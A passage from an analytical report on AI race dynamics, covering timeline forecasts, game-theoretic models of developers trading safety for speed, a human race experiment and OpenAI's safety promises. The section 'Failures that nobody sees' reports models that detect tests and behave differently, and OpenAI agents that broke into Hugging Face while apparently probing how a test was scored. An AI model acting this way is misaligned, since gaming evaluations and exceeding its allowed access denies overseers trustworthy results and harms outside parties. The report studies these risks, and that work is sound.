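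A shortage of computing power for training could also slow progress. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) estimated that algorithms had improved 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the largest models but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If many improvements help only in bigger training runs, a company that stopped enlarging its runs would gain less and less from better algorithms, however many AI researchers it had. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) expect growth in training compute and human labor to slow. Revenue from more capable AI could ease the shortage by paying for more chips, but Cunningham and colleagues expect this feedback to be slower than feedback through software.

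### Gains that stay narrow

AI might accelerate its own development without improving much at other work. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than broad acceleration, because AI learns fastest where a computer can check the answer. A computer can check many improvements to algorithms but mostly can't check business judgment.

The same unevenness can slow AI research itself. If building a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them, total efficiency can at most double, even if the improved process ends up needing no computing power at all. Some improvements also have a natural limit. For example, code that uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. AI could therefore produce a spurt of progress that ends when people have to work on whatever remains.

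Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that a system cannot become good at solving problems it never meets, so general superintelligence would require slow and expensive use in the real world. Cunningham and colleagues allow that a system built to raise benchmark scores could discover a way to learn from very few examples, which would turn narrow progress into broad progress.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that safety research, which includes alignment, may be harder to speed up than capability research because safety is harder to measure, especially if systems hide misbehavior. A developer that spent the same share of its budget on safety might then have done less safety work by the time it reached a given level of capability.

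### From 16 hours to 2,000

Forecasters who agree about feedback can still get very different dates from METR's measurements if they assume different doubling times. In May 2026, METR put the 50% time horizon of an early Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours. Growing from 16 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes about seven doublings. If the horizon doubles every 89 days, it would reach a working year in about 20 months, in early 2028. Doubling every four months, it would take 28 months, until autumn 2028, and doubling every seven months, it would take 49 months, until mid-2030.

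The true starting point may be higher, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure. Choosing a different milestone has a larger effect than changing the starting point. The table gives the months needed to reach 2,000 hours.

| Measure | Starting point | Doublings | At 89 days | At four months | At seven months |
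|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon on METR's tasks | 16 hours | 7 | 20 | 28 | 49 |
| 80% horizon on METR's tasks | 4 hours | 9 | 26 | 36 | 63 |
| 80% horizon on OpenAI's own research tasks | 16 minutes | 13 | 38 | 52 | 91 |

The 16-minute figure is Naam's adjusted estimate for the autumn of 2026, so the last row gives dates from the end of 2029 to 2034. He would expect even later dates, because he finds that performance on real tasks is improving more slowly than benchmark scores imply.

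An adoption lag can add much more. Suppose a forecaster accepts the 50% horizon and the four-month doubling time, and so expects AI to handle year-long tasks in autumn 2028. If AI then takes 20 years to reorganize the economy, as electricity did in the fastest American factories, the transformation comes in 2048. Another forecaster could agree with every step but report 2028, because that is when the capability exists.

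### Disagreements about words and about facts

The 20-year difference in that example comes entirely from the choice of milestone. Some public arguments about AGI have the same cause. According to the economics blog Noahpinion, AGI is already here, though little in the world has changed, while the Forecasting Research Institute's panel uses a far more demanding definition. Assumptions about policy cause similar confusion, because a substantial deliberate slowdown would leave the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 untested rather than refuted.

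Even if forecasters agreed on definitions, they would still have substantive disagreements. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, working in the same organization and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. Evidence could settle some of these disagreements.

| Disputed fact | Would push short forecasts later | Would push long forecasts earlier |
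|---|---|---|
| Whether benchmark gains carry over to real work | Scores rise through 2027 while companies' internal 80% horizons stay below an hour | AI reliably completes research projects lasting weeks without help |
| Whether the feedback sustains itself | Progress slows once a company stops adding staff and chips | Progress keeps accelerating with the same staff and chips |
| Whether labor can replace computing power | Doubling researchers without more chips adds little | Doubling researchers adds nearly as much as doubling both |
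| How quickly the economy adopts capable AI | Firms take many years to reorganize around systems that can already do the work | Hospitals and law firms reorganize within a year or two |

Sarma and colleagues give two similar triggers for reconsidering long timelines: AI that completes multiweek software projects on its own, and the automation of more than half of AI research. This automation alone would support a forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive soon, but would not show that an intelligence explosion must follow.

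The most useful evidence on how labor and computing power each affect research progress would come from a company that varied the two separately. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving research teams random amounts of each, using AI labor instead of people to reduce the cost. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

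## A model of rivals trading safety for speed, and the reasons a developer has to be safe

Developers have to decide how much safety work to do before anyone knows which forecast is right. In the payoff table that introduced the neglect argument, each firm could only finish its alignment work or rush. In practice, a firm can do more or less of that work, and it usually has some idea of how far ahead or behind it is. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a simple model with both features. The journal *AI & Society* published a version of the paper in 2016, and many later models of AI races start from its model.

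### The rules of the race

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0, for no precautions, and 1, for complete safety. Its score is *c* − *s*, so raising safety lowers the score by the same amount. The team with the highest score builds its AI first, and that team's safety level is the probability that the AI works as intended. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

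A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity toward the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

The maximum μ sets how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When μ is close to 0, the teams are about equally capable, so the least careful one wins, and in equilibrium no team takes any precautions.

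### Why the leader cannot simply be careful

Suppose all capabilities are public and NovaMind, the firm from the earlier example, leads its closest rival, Chronos, by Δ (delta). NovaMind chooses a safety level *s*. Chronos can accept defeat, which is worth (1 − *e*)*s* because Chronos still benefits somewhat if NovaMind's AI works. Or it can overtake NovaMind by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. That number is then its chance of avoiding disaster, and so also its payoff. Overtaking is worth more when

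*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*

which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. NovaMind cannot be safer than Δ/*e* without losing the race. It also has no reason to be less safe, because it would win anyway and would only make a disaster more likely. In equilibrium, where neither firm gains by changing only its own choice, the winner's safety level is therefore

*s* = Δ/*e*

or 1 if Δ/*e* is greater than 1. The table gives Chronos's payoffs when NovaMind's lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5.

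| NovaMind's safety level | Chronos accepts defeat | Chronos overtakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

NovaMind settles on a safety level of 0.4, so a disaster is 60% likely. Chronos settles on 0.2 and still loses. If both firms had been completely safe, NovaMind would still have won, with a payoff of 1 instead of 0.4, and Chronos would have had 0.5 instead of 0.2. But complete safety would not last, because Chronos could win by cutting its safety to just under 0.8. NovaMind would respond with a small cut, and Chronos would cut again, until they reached 0.4 and 0.2.

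NovaMind's safety would fall to 0.2 if enmity were 1. If enmity kept its original value and NovaMind's lead were 0.5, it could be completely safe.

### More teams, more enmity, more information

To find the overall risk, Armstrong and colleagues drew each team's capability at random, with every value from 0 to μ equally likely, and compared three levels of knowledge. When μ is 2, capabilities can differ by up to twice as much as safety levels, and their formulas give these chances of disaster.

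| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Greater enmity always increases the risk, and extra teams usually do. When capabilities are public, adding teams makes the contest at the top closer. The average lead with *n* teams is μ/(*n* + 1), which for μ = 2 is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five. When nobody knows any capability, each team has a 1/*n* chance of winning, and a cut in safety hurts it only if it wins. That chance is a half with two teams and a fifth with five, so a team loses less by being careless when there are more teams. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a newer model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues with a similar result, in which dividing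 an industry among more firms shifts its resources toward speed.

The exception is when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. If μ is 5 and enmity is 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1% with five.

Information about capabilities can raise or lower the risk. A team that does not know where it stands cannot tell whether cutting safety would change the result, and usually it would not. Once it learns that a rival is slightly ahead, it knows that a small cut would let it win. The leader knows this too and has to cut first. Public information can also reduce the pressure to cut safety by revealing a large gap, but in most of these calculations the harm from close contests is larger. When μ and enmity are both low, the risk can be lower with public information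 than when each team knows only its own capability. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 1, the risk is 42% with public information and 56% with private knowledge. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, a later model of rival states, also finds that revealing capabilities has opposing effects.

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can undermine the trust that an agreement needs, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that AI companies should keep their progress secret. Not knowing about rivals' progress helps firms that are certain to compete, but firms need that information to hold one another to an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues have more confidence in merging teams, sharing discoveries and steering research toward methods that reward risk-taking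 less.

### Changing the assumptions

The teams in the model choose once and race for a single prize. Askell and colleagues point out that AI companies may instead compete to stay ahead indefinitely. A company that cuts corners this year would then face the same rivals next year, when they can retaliate. The length of a race can also change how much risk is worth taking. Very rapid progress would make the contest more like the single choice in the model.

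The model also assumes that the highest score always wins, so even a tiny cut in safety can decide the race. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a lead only improves the odds of winning, and it helps less when the technology is more uncertain. That should weaken the incentive to cut safety. In the model of rival states, too, races are usually more dangerous when small leads are decisive.

Firms could also agree to share the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models firms that can promise in advance to donate part of any enormous profits. Losing is then less bad relative to winning, which has the same effect as lower enmity. In the example with NovaMind and Chronos, suppose the winner must give half its prize to causes that both firms value at 80% of money they keep. Enmity in effect falls from 0.5 to 0.28, and NovaMind's safety rises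 from 0.4 to 0.72. Even after the donation, NovaMind's payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.65 and Chronos's from 0.2 to 0.47. Bova and colleagues find that firms gain the most from such a deal when competition is most dangerous. Its weak point is enforcement, because a company that had just built transformative AI might be able to obstruct the courts.

Changing the assumption that a disaster leaves every team with nothing can make the race more or less dangerous. If the winner would keep a tenth of the prize even after a disaster, perhaps because most of the victims are outsiders and it cannot pay all the damages it owes them, NovaMind's safety in the example falls from 0.4 to 0.2. If a disaster instead ruins only the company that caused it and leaves the other with a payoff of 0.3, Chronos has less to fear from letting NovaMind take the risk, and NovaMind's safety rises to about 0.63. Developers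 therefore have the strongest incentive to prevent accidents that would ruin them and spare their competitors, and less incentive to prevent a catastrophe that would hit everyone, even though it would do far more harm.

Finally, each team in the model knows exactly how safe its own system is. Real developers can be overconfident, and they disagree about what is safe even when they try to act responsibly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 count of 72 projects in 37 countries aiming to build artificial general intelligence, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. A developer that sees no danger believes it gives up nothing by cutting precautions, and the least cautious developer may decide the outcome for everyone.

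### What customers, courts and regulators add

A company has reasons to make its products safe even when it has no competitors. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, name market demand, liability law and regulation as sources of pressure. In theory, if companies and customers had perfect information about the harm a product might do, the company would invest the right amount in safety.

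The pressure to be safe need not come only from money. Askell and colleagues assume that companies care only about profit because that is close to the worst case, but they do not find the assumption plausible. Managers and employees also care about what their products do to people. Askell and colleagues even worry that describing companies as purely profit-driven could help make them so.

All three sources are weaker for AI than for most products, partly because complex models are hard to judge. Also, the people an AI system harms are often not the people who buy it. A court may buy software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, but its errors harm the defendants. People not yet born cannot sue or take their business elsewhere. AI companies can also relocate fairly easily, so a country with strict rules may lose companies without making the world safer. Customers can wait to see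 which systems fail only if they can recover from the failures.

Liability and regulation do not have to remove the whole temptation to cheat. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, being careful paid only if *p*, the probability that the rival was careful too, exceeded 2, which is impossible. Suppose, though, that a firm that rushes expects to lose an amount *F* through fines, lawsuits and lost customers. Being careful then pays if

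*p* > 2 − *F*

An expected loss of 1 or less does not change a firm's best choice. With an expected loss of 1.5, a firm does better by being careful as long as it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to be careful too. With an expected loss above 2, it does better by being careful whatever its rival does.

Because *F* is an expected loss, it depends on the chance that anyone discovers the neglect. If the penalty is 2 and regulators discover 90% of neglect, *F* is 1.8 and a firm needs only 20% confidence in its rival to choose safety. If they discover 10%, *F* is 0.2 and a firm does better by rushing whatever its rival does. Raising *F* back to 1.8 would then require a penalty nine times as large, and a company may not have that much to lose.

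Askell and colleagues suggest making cooperation easier through joint safety research, rewards such as early access to new computing power, and outside scrutiny of AI development. They recommend increasing openness in steps, so that no firm risks much before the others respond. But it is rarely clear when a firm has broken an agreement to develop AI responsibly. A firm can test slightly less every month without clearly violating the agreement, and rivals who suspect this may start to do the same.

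### Shah's case that developers will fix what goes wrong

In August 2019 Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, gave several reasons to expect developers to be careful without much outside pressure. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, he estimated a roughly 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause extinction by working against people, even if nobody outside mainstream AI research did any more to prevent it. Bergal (2019), in *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, called this estimate unusually high, and Shah felt he was probably too confident.

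Shah's main reason was that he expected AI to improve gradually. Systems should then fail in small ways before they can fail catastrophically, and researchers will study and correct the failures. For example, he said that unfair decisions by AI systems had prompted much research into fairness. Developers had kept using the systems in the meantime, which he thought was right because the benefits outweighed the harm.

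He also doubted that competition would push developers into ignoring safety, because a developer that loses control of its AI destroys itself as well as its rivals. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, each side gains from being able to destroy the other. He did not expect a point at which anyone could declare the race won, because the first company or country to reach a given capability would gain some power over its rivals but would have to keep improving.

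Armstrong and colleagues already assume that a disaster would also hit the developer, so that fact alone does not answer them. NovaMind and Chronos both get nothing after a disaster, yet NovaMind still accepts a 60% risk of one. Shah's argument works only if losing the race is much less bad than a disaster, meaning that enmity (*e*) is low in the model. If losing is a twentieth as bad as extinction, *e* is 0.05, and a lead of just 0.05 is enough for complete safety. His point that nobody wins the race once and for all supports a low value of *e*.

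Enmity that low seems plausible between companies, since a firm can still sell products after a competitor succeeds, and its staff can find other jobs. It may be much higher between governments. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes a warning from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that officials could come to accept a double-digit risk of losing control if they found falling behind a rival intolerable. Shah similarly said he would be a bit worried if the United States and China came to believe that whoever built AGI first would win everything, but even then he expected the fear of extinction to make both sides more careful.

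He was much less optimistic about sudden progress. If AI went from below human level to thousands of times beyond it within a week, he would put the chance of doom at about 70%, because nobody would have time to learn from smaller failures. His argument therefore depends on a long enough takeoff.

### Alignment that improves the product

Some safety work also makes a system more useful, so that work does not conflict with speed. People preferred InstructGPT to a much larger model that lacked its training, and customers will soon stop using a coding assistant that deletes their files. A commenter in *ai arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the model, argued that teams would need to be safe in at least some respects for their systems to work in the real world.

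Suppose the model changes so that the first 0.3 of safety doesn't slow NovaMind or Chronos, because customers want it anyway. Chronos then gains nothing by going below 0.3, so NovaMind can exceed 0.3 by its full lead and still win, which raises its safety from 0.4 to 0.5. If only the first 0.1 has no effect on speed, NovaMind's safety stays at 0.4, because it was already doing that much. Alignment work that customers want therefore makes the race safer only if it goes far enough. Work beyond what customers will pay for, including most work on how a model behaves when nobody is checking, still slows developers down.

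### Failures that nobody sees

The reasons to be safe all depend on somebody detecting the problem. Customers avoid products they know to be bad, courts award damages for harm that victims can trace to a company, and Shah's researchers correct failures they have observed. Misaligned AI could be hard to detect because a system pursuing the wrong goal may have reason to hide it. Shah agreed that extinction would almost certainly involve deception, but said he would be very surprised if developers had not caught an AI deceiving them in a less serious case first. He admitted that he had no particular argument to rule out their missing it.

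The evidence so far partly supports him on that point. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites several studies that found deception in existing systems, none of which has caused a catastrophe, so researchers have received the kind of early warning he expected. But it also notes that frontier models can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behavior in response, citing a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues and OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model of September 2026.

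If a model can recognize tests, it is harder for developers to know whether a correction has worked. Suppose they catch a model breaking a rule in 20% of tests and retrain it until it breaks the rule in none. The model may have stopped breaking the rule altogether, or it may have learned to follow the rule only when a situation looks like a test, and its score would be the same either way. A developer under pressure to release the model has an obvious reason to accept the first explanation, because ruling out the second could take months of work that customers won't see.

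An incident in July 2026 suggests that a developer can miss even conspicuous misbehavior for a while. During a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which investigated the attack, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring worked. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI then moved to contain them and later paused part of its training. Shah would have predicted that response to a failure everyone could see, but the agents had already harmed an outside company by then. One incident cannot establish how often developers miss such behavior, and the failures most relevant to that question are those still undiscovered.

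Experts disagree about whether developers would detect a seriously misaligned system before it became too powerful to stop. If developers failed to detect it, a run of good test results could make matters worse by encouraging companies and governments to relax. Shah's optimism also depends on developers who detect a problem looking for its cause instead of patching the symptom and releasing the system again. He considered this an important disagreement with more pessimistic researchers, and said that studies of how AI researchers deal with problems in practice could change his mind.

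## Short races and long races: an evolutionary model and an experiment with people

Teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their safety level only once, so the model can't be used to test whether developers would behave better in a race lasting decades than in one ending next year. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) presents a model that allows this comparison. In each round, firms choose between safe and unsafe development and earn money from selling products, while competing for a large prize at the end of the race.

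### The rules

Two firms race for a prize *B*, which takes *W* rounds of safe development to reach. Playing safe costs a firm *c* each round. Playing unsafe costs nothing and is *v* times as fast, so a firm that always plays unsafe finishes in *W*/*v* rounds. Each round, the firms also share a market worth *b* in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish takes the whole prize, and firms that finish together split it.

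A firm that always plays unsafe has a probability *d* of a disaster that destroys all its gains, and playing unsafe half the time halves that probability. Each round a firm plays unsafe, outsiders discover this with probability *q*, and then nobody buys its product that round.

A firm can be always safe, always unsafe or conditionally safe, which means it plays safe in the first round and then copies its rival's previous move. Evolutionary game theory models a population of such players, who sometimes compare results with another player and tend to copy whoever did better. A strategy prevails if most players use it in the long run, allowing for occasional mistakes and experiments.

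### When the prize is near

If the prize is large and only a few rounds away, the market hardly matters. Two safe firms each earn about *B*/2*W* per round. Two unsafe firms also split the prize but reach it sooner, so each earns (1 − *d*)*vB*/2*W* on average. The firms do better together by playing safe when 1 > (1 − *d*)*v*, which means

*d* > 1 − 1/*v*

Copying may still favor unsafe play, because an unsafe firm that meets a safe one takes the whole prize. Suppose the population is evenly split between the two strategies. A safe firm earns *B*/2*W* against another safe firm and almost nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe firm earns (1 − *d*)*vB*/*W* against a safe firm and half as much against another unsafe one. Safe play earns more on average, and so tends to spread, when 1 > 3*v*(1 − *d*), which means

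*d* > 1 − 1/(3*v*)

If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, unsafe play prevails and the firms gain from it, because reaching the prize sooner makes up for the disasters. Above 78%, safe play prevails without any regulation. Between the two, in what Han and colleagues call the dilemma zone, unsafe play prevails even though every firm would be better off if all played safe.

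The table gives a firm's average payoff per round when the prize is 10,000, the race takes 100 rounds, the market is worth 4, safety costs 1 and outsiders discover unsafe play half the time.

| Chance of disaster | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival | What prevails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51 | 61.2 | 121.0 | 1.8 | Unsafe play, to the firms' benefit |
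| 60% | 51 | 30.6 | 60.5 | 1.8 | Unsafe play, at the firms' expense |
| 90% | 51 | 7.7 | 15.1 | 1.8 | Safe play |

The 60% row is a prisoner's dilemma like the one facing NovaMind and Chronos. Han and colleagues simulated the 60% and 90% cases with the same numbers. Unsafe firms took over in the 60% case, while safe and conditionally safe firms took over in the 90% case.

Conditional safety does not help in a short race. A conditionally safe firm starts to retaliate in the second round, but its unsafe rival is already ahead and stays ahead. Adding competitors makes the problem worse, because one unsafe firm is enough to take the prize from all the others. With five firms, the dilemma zone runs from 33% to 94%.

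### When the prize is far off

In a very long race, the prize adds almost nothing to each round, so firms care mainly about the market. Two safe firms earn *b*/2 − *c* per round, and two unsafe firms earn (1 − *d*)(1 − *q*²)*b*/2. Speed no longer affects this comparison, because firms moving at the same pace split the market evenly whatever that pace is. Safe play is better for the firms together when

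*d* > 1 − (*b* − 2*c*)/(*b*(1 − *q*²))

With the same market and safety cost as before, and no chance of discovery, this threshold is 50%. Conditionally safe firms start to prevail at half that level, 25%. They earn 1 per round against each other and about 2 against an unsafe rival, whose behavior they copy after the first round. An unsafe firm earns 2(1 − *d*) against either type of firm. In an evenly split population, conditionally safe firms therefore do better than unsafe ones when 3 > 4(1 − *d*), which is true when *d* is above 25%.

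| | Short race | Long race, no discovery | Long race, unsafe play discovered half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe play is better for the firms together if the chance of disaster is above | 33% | 50% | 33% |
| Safe or conditionally safe play prevails if the chance of disaster is above | 78% | 25% | 0% |

A long race reverses the dilemma. If the chance of disaster is 40% and nobody discovers unsafe play, two unsafe firms would each earn 1.2 per round, while two safe firms would each earn only 1, but conditional safety still prevails. Han and colleagues conclude that policy may then need to encourage risk-taking.

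This conclusion depends on a questionable assumption in their payoffs that a conditionally safe firm facing an unsafe rival never suffers a disaster, even though it plays unsafe in every round after the first. When they let a disaster ruin the rival too, the threshold for conditional safety rises to 50% and the long-race dilemma disappears. The short-race thresholds do not change.

### When regulation helps

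In a short race, regulation improves the firms' results only in the dilemma zone. Above it, firms play safe anyway, and below it, a rule enforcing safety would delay a prize they would rather have early. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2022) wrote in an article for general readers that the races due to end soonest are the most important to regulate, and that one rule for all races would work badly.

The penalty also has to affect the prize. In the table for the short race, an unsafe firm that is discovered half the time loses about 1 point per round, while the prize is worth 150 to it. Excluding the firm from the market for many later rounds makes no difference either. But if a regulator could deny an unsafe winner the prize 45% of the time, then with a 60% chance of disaster, the firm's chance of keeping the prize would fall from 40% to 22%, just low enough for safe play to prevail. In a long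 race, losing sales deters unsafe play much more strongly. If outsiders discover unsafe play about half the time, always-safe firms prevail even with no risk of disaster.

In this model, "collectively worthwhile" refers only to the developers' payoffs. A regulator who followed this standard would accept a one-in-three chance of disaster in exchange for finishing a third sooner. Suppose each disaster also cost the public ten times what a safe firm expects to earn from the race. The risk above which safe play is preferable would then fall from 33% to about 4%. If disasters mainly hurt outsiders, the range of risks for which regulation only slows useful work could be very small.

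### Developers with more rivals than others

In the original model, any firm may meet any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) lets some developers compete with many rivals and others with few. Almost nothing changed when each developer had the same number of neighbors on a grid. Adding a few hubs, developers that compete with many others, made unsafe play less common in the short-race dilemma zone but did not eliminate it.

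In short races, the best-connected developers, or hubs, tend to adopt safe play, and the developers around them copy it. Cimpeanu and colleagues then made hubs play safe permanently. In short races this reduced unsafe play substantially where it was harmful, and much less where developers benefited from it. In long races, making only the largest hub play safe was usually enough to convert a population of 1,000 to safe play, even when developers would have gained from taking risks.

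This suggests that a regulator could concentrate on a few influential developers, but the hubs are influential because their winnings from many separate races are added up. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's winnings by its number of rivals, the benefit nearly vanished. They also gave every unsafe developer the same speed, so their results do not apply to a company with a large technical lead. A handful of frontier developers who all compete with one another may resemble the original model more than a network with hubs.

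### An experiment with 340 people

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports an experiment in which people played a version of this game. The researchers recruited 471 participants through the online platform Prolific, and 340 completed the study. Each took the role of a company racing against one other participant. A safe choice moved the company one step forward, and an unsafe choice moved it 1.5 steps.

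The payoffs for each round match the earlier model:

| | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| You play safe | 1 point | 0.6 points |
| You play unsafe | 2.4 points | 2 points |

The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20% chance of being the last, for an average of nine. Whoever had moved furthest won 100 points, worth £2. A winner, or a player who tied, then risked a setback and losing all their points from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Losers did not face this risk. The prize averaged about 11 points per round and the market 4, so this was a short race.

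Two players who always chose safe could expect 59 points each. The table compares that option with mutual unsafe play. It also compares the evolutionary model's predictions with what people did after the first round. The predictions come from *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026), which reanalyzed the data.

| Maximum risk | Expected points each if both always choose unsafe | Predicted share of unsafe choices | Observed share |
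|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61.2 | 99% | 64% |
| 60% | 27.2 | 98% | 56% |
| 90% | 6.8 | 2% | 56% |

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no detectable difference, and people who accepted riskier gambles in a separate task were no more likely to choose the unsafe option.

The researchers added the 10% group after seeing how the first participants behaved. People in that group chose unsafe more often than those in the other two, by about a third of a standard deviation. But 69% of them were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference in unsafe choices was no longer statistically significant in regressions that controlled for nationality and other characteristics, so even this modest effect of risk is uncertain.

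Fernández Domingos and Han could make the evolutionary model resemble the results by assuming that players only weakly favor successful strategies and often switch at random. That much randomness can easily produce shares near half, so the fit is weak evidence that people reason like the model's players.

### Copying and catching up

The two findings that attracted the most attention came from exploratory analyses. The stronger is that participants copied their rivals. The odds that a participant would choose unsafe were about 2.3 times as high after a rival's unsafe choice as after a safe one. A participant with a 50% chance of choosing unsafe after a rival's safe choice would have about a 70% chance after an unsafe one.

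Some of this apparent copying may reflect differences between pairs, since two people who both tend to take risks will often make the same choice. The regression the researchers had planned in advance allows for such differences. In that regression, the effect on someone who had just played safe was less than half as large on the logarithmic scale and narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.057).

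The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe, each step a participant was behind raised their odds of choosing unsafe by about a third (*p* = 0.048). That would raise a 50% chance to 57%, and to put a participant a full step behind, the rival must make two more unsafe choices than the participant. The effect is no longer statistically significant if the analysis leaves out the participant's first-round choice. Among people who had just chosen unsafe, the estimates are reversed, with those ahead slightly more likely to choose unsafe again.

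Pham and colleagues also found that the rival's last move best predicted what people did. When they sorted participants into four rough patterns of play, half fitted a pattern of aggressive openings and copying, and only 5.6% fitted a catch-up pattern. The experiment therefore moderately supports the idea that unsafe behavior spreads from one competitor to another, but gives little support to the idea that whoever is behind becomes reckless.

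### From a £2 prize to a company

Companies could be more careful than these players. They have lawyers and safety staff, they have reputations to protect, and they can lose far more than the few pounds at stake in a 20-minute game with a stranger. They could also be less careful, because the prize is much larger and some of the harm would fall on other people, whereas in the experiment a setback hurt only the player who caused it.

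Two features of the game limit the comparison further. Participants could see whether their rival had just played safe, while companies see one another's products but little of the testing behind them. A company that copies its rivals may therefore be reacting to what it suspects about their testing. Losing also protected a participant from a setback, so staying slightly behind was an advantage when the risk was high. A catastrophe that hit everyone would not spare the company in second place.

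More important, every participant had a rival and every race followed the same rule about when to end, so the experiment cannot show whether competition or a shorter race increases unsafe play. It can show only how people behave in a short race. Even there, inattention might partly explain why the share of unsafe play was 56% at both 60% and 90% risk, although everyone had to pass a comprehension test.

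Language models are no better as substitutes for companies. When Pham and colleagues had seven models play the same game, the share of unsafe choices over the first five rounds ranged from 17% to 83% across models. In a separate test, an eighth, smaller model recalled the rules 97% of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time.

### Do shorter timelines mean more neglect?

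The evolutionary model supports this claim only for some levels of risk. If nobody discovers unsafe play, shortening the race changes the outcome from mostly safe to unsafe when the chance of disaster is between 25% and 78%. In both kinds of race, firms play unsafe below that range and safe above it. If outsiders discover unsafe play half the time, shortening the race changes the outcome at any risk up to 78%, because discovery deters firms only in the long race.

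A race is short in this sense when the prize, divided by the years remaining, is much larger than current annual sales. Suppose that being first is worth $1 trillion and the market is worth $50 billion a year. If the prize is two years away, it is worth $500 billion a year, ten times the market. If it is 20 years away, the two are equal. In the model, conditional safety begins to prevail close to this point if the chance of disaster is 60%. If the market doubles and the prize does not, the point comes at ten years instead of 20.

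Growing revenue could therefore make developers more careful even as the milestone gets closer, if customers would leave a company they caught neglecting safety. The prize may also be smaller than the model assumes. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticizes existing models for focusing on winner-takes-all races, because several advanced systems might coexist. But if a superhuman AI researcher is a year away and would give its owner a lasting advantage, revenue from ordinary sales is unlikely to outweigh the prize.

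Developers act on when they expect the race to end, and they may be wrong. A company convinced that it will end in 2027 has the incentives of a short race even if the milestone is decades away. Han and colleagues suggest that talk about how close AGI is could strongly influence the race, though they did not model this.

A shorter timeline may also make unsafe development more dangerous. In the model, a high enough risk leads firms back to safe development, because they see which strategies have worked and copy them. Companies racing to build transformative AI have no finished races to learn from. If haste raises the chance of disaster from 60% to 85% but they still believe it is 60%, they will continue to develop unsafely.

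## OpenAI: safety promises and practice since 2018

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has made public promises about safety since 2018. Comparing them with its later actions tests the neglect argument on a real developer, which neither a formal model nor a game played for £2 can do. But competition is only one reason a company might fall short of a promise. Others include high costs, mistakes and changes of mind. Up to 2025, the record mostly supports the neglect argument. In 2026, after AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing got into outside systems, the company twice stopped work on its strongest models and withheld one it had planned to release.

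### Stepping aside for a safer rival

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". It therefore committed to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

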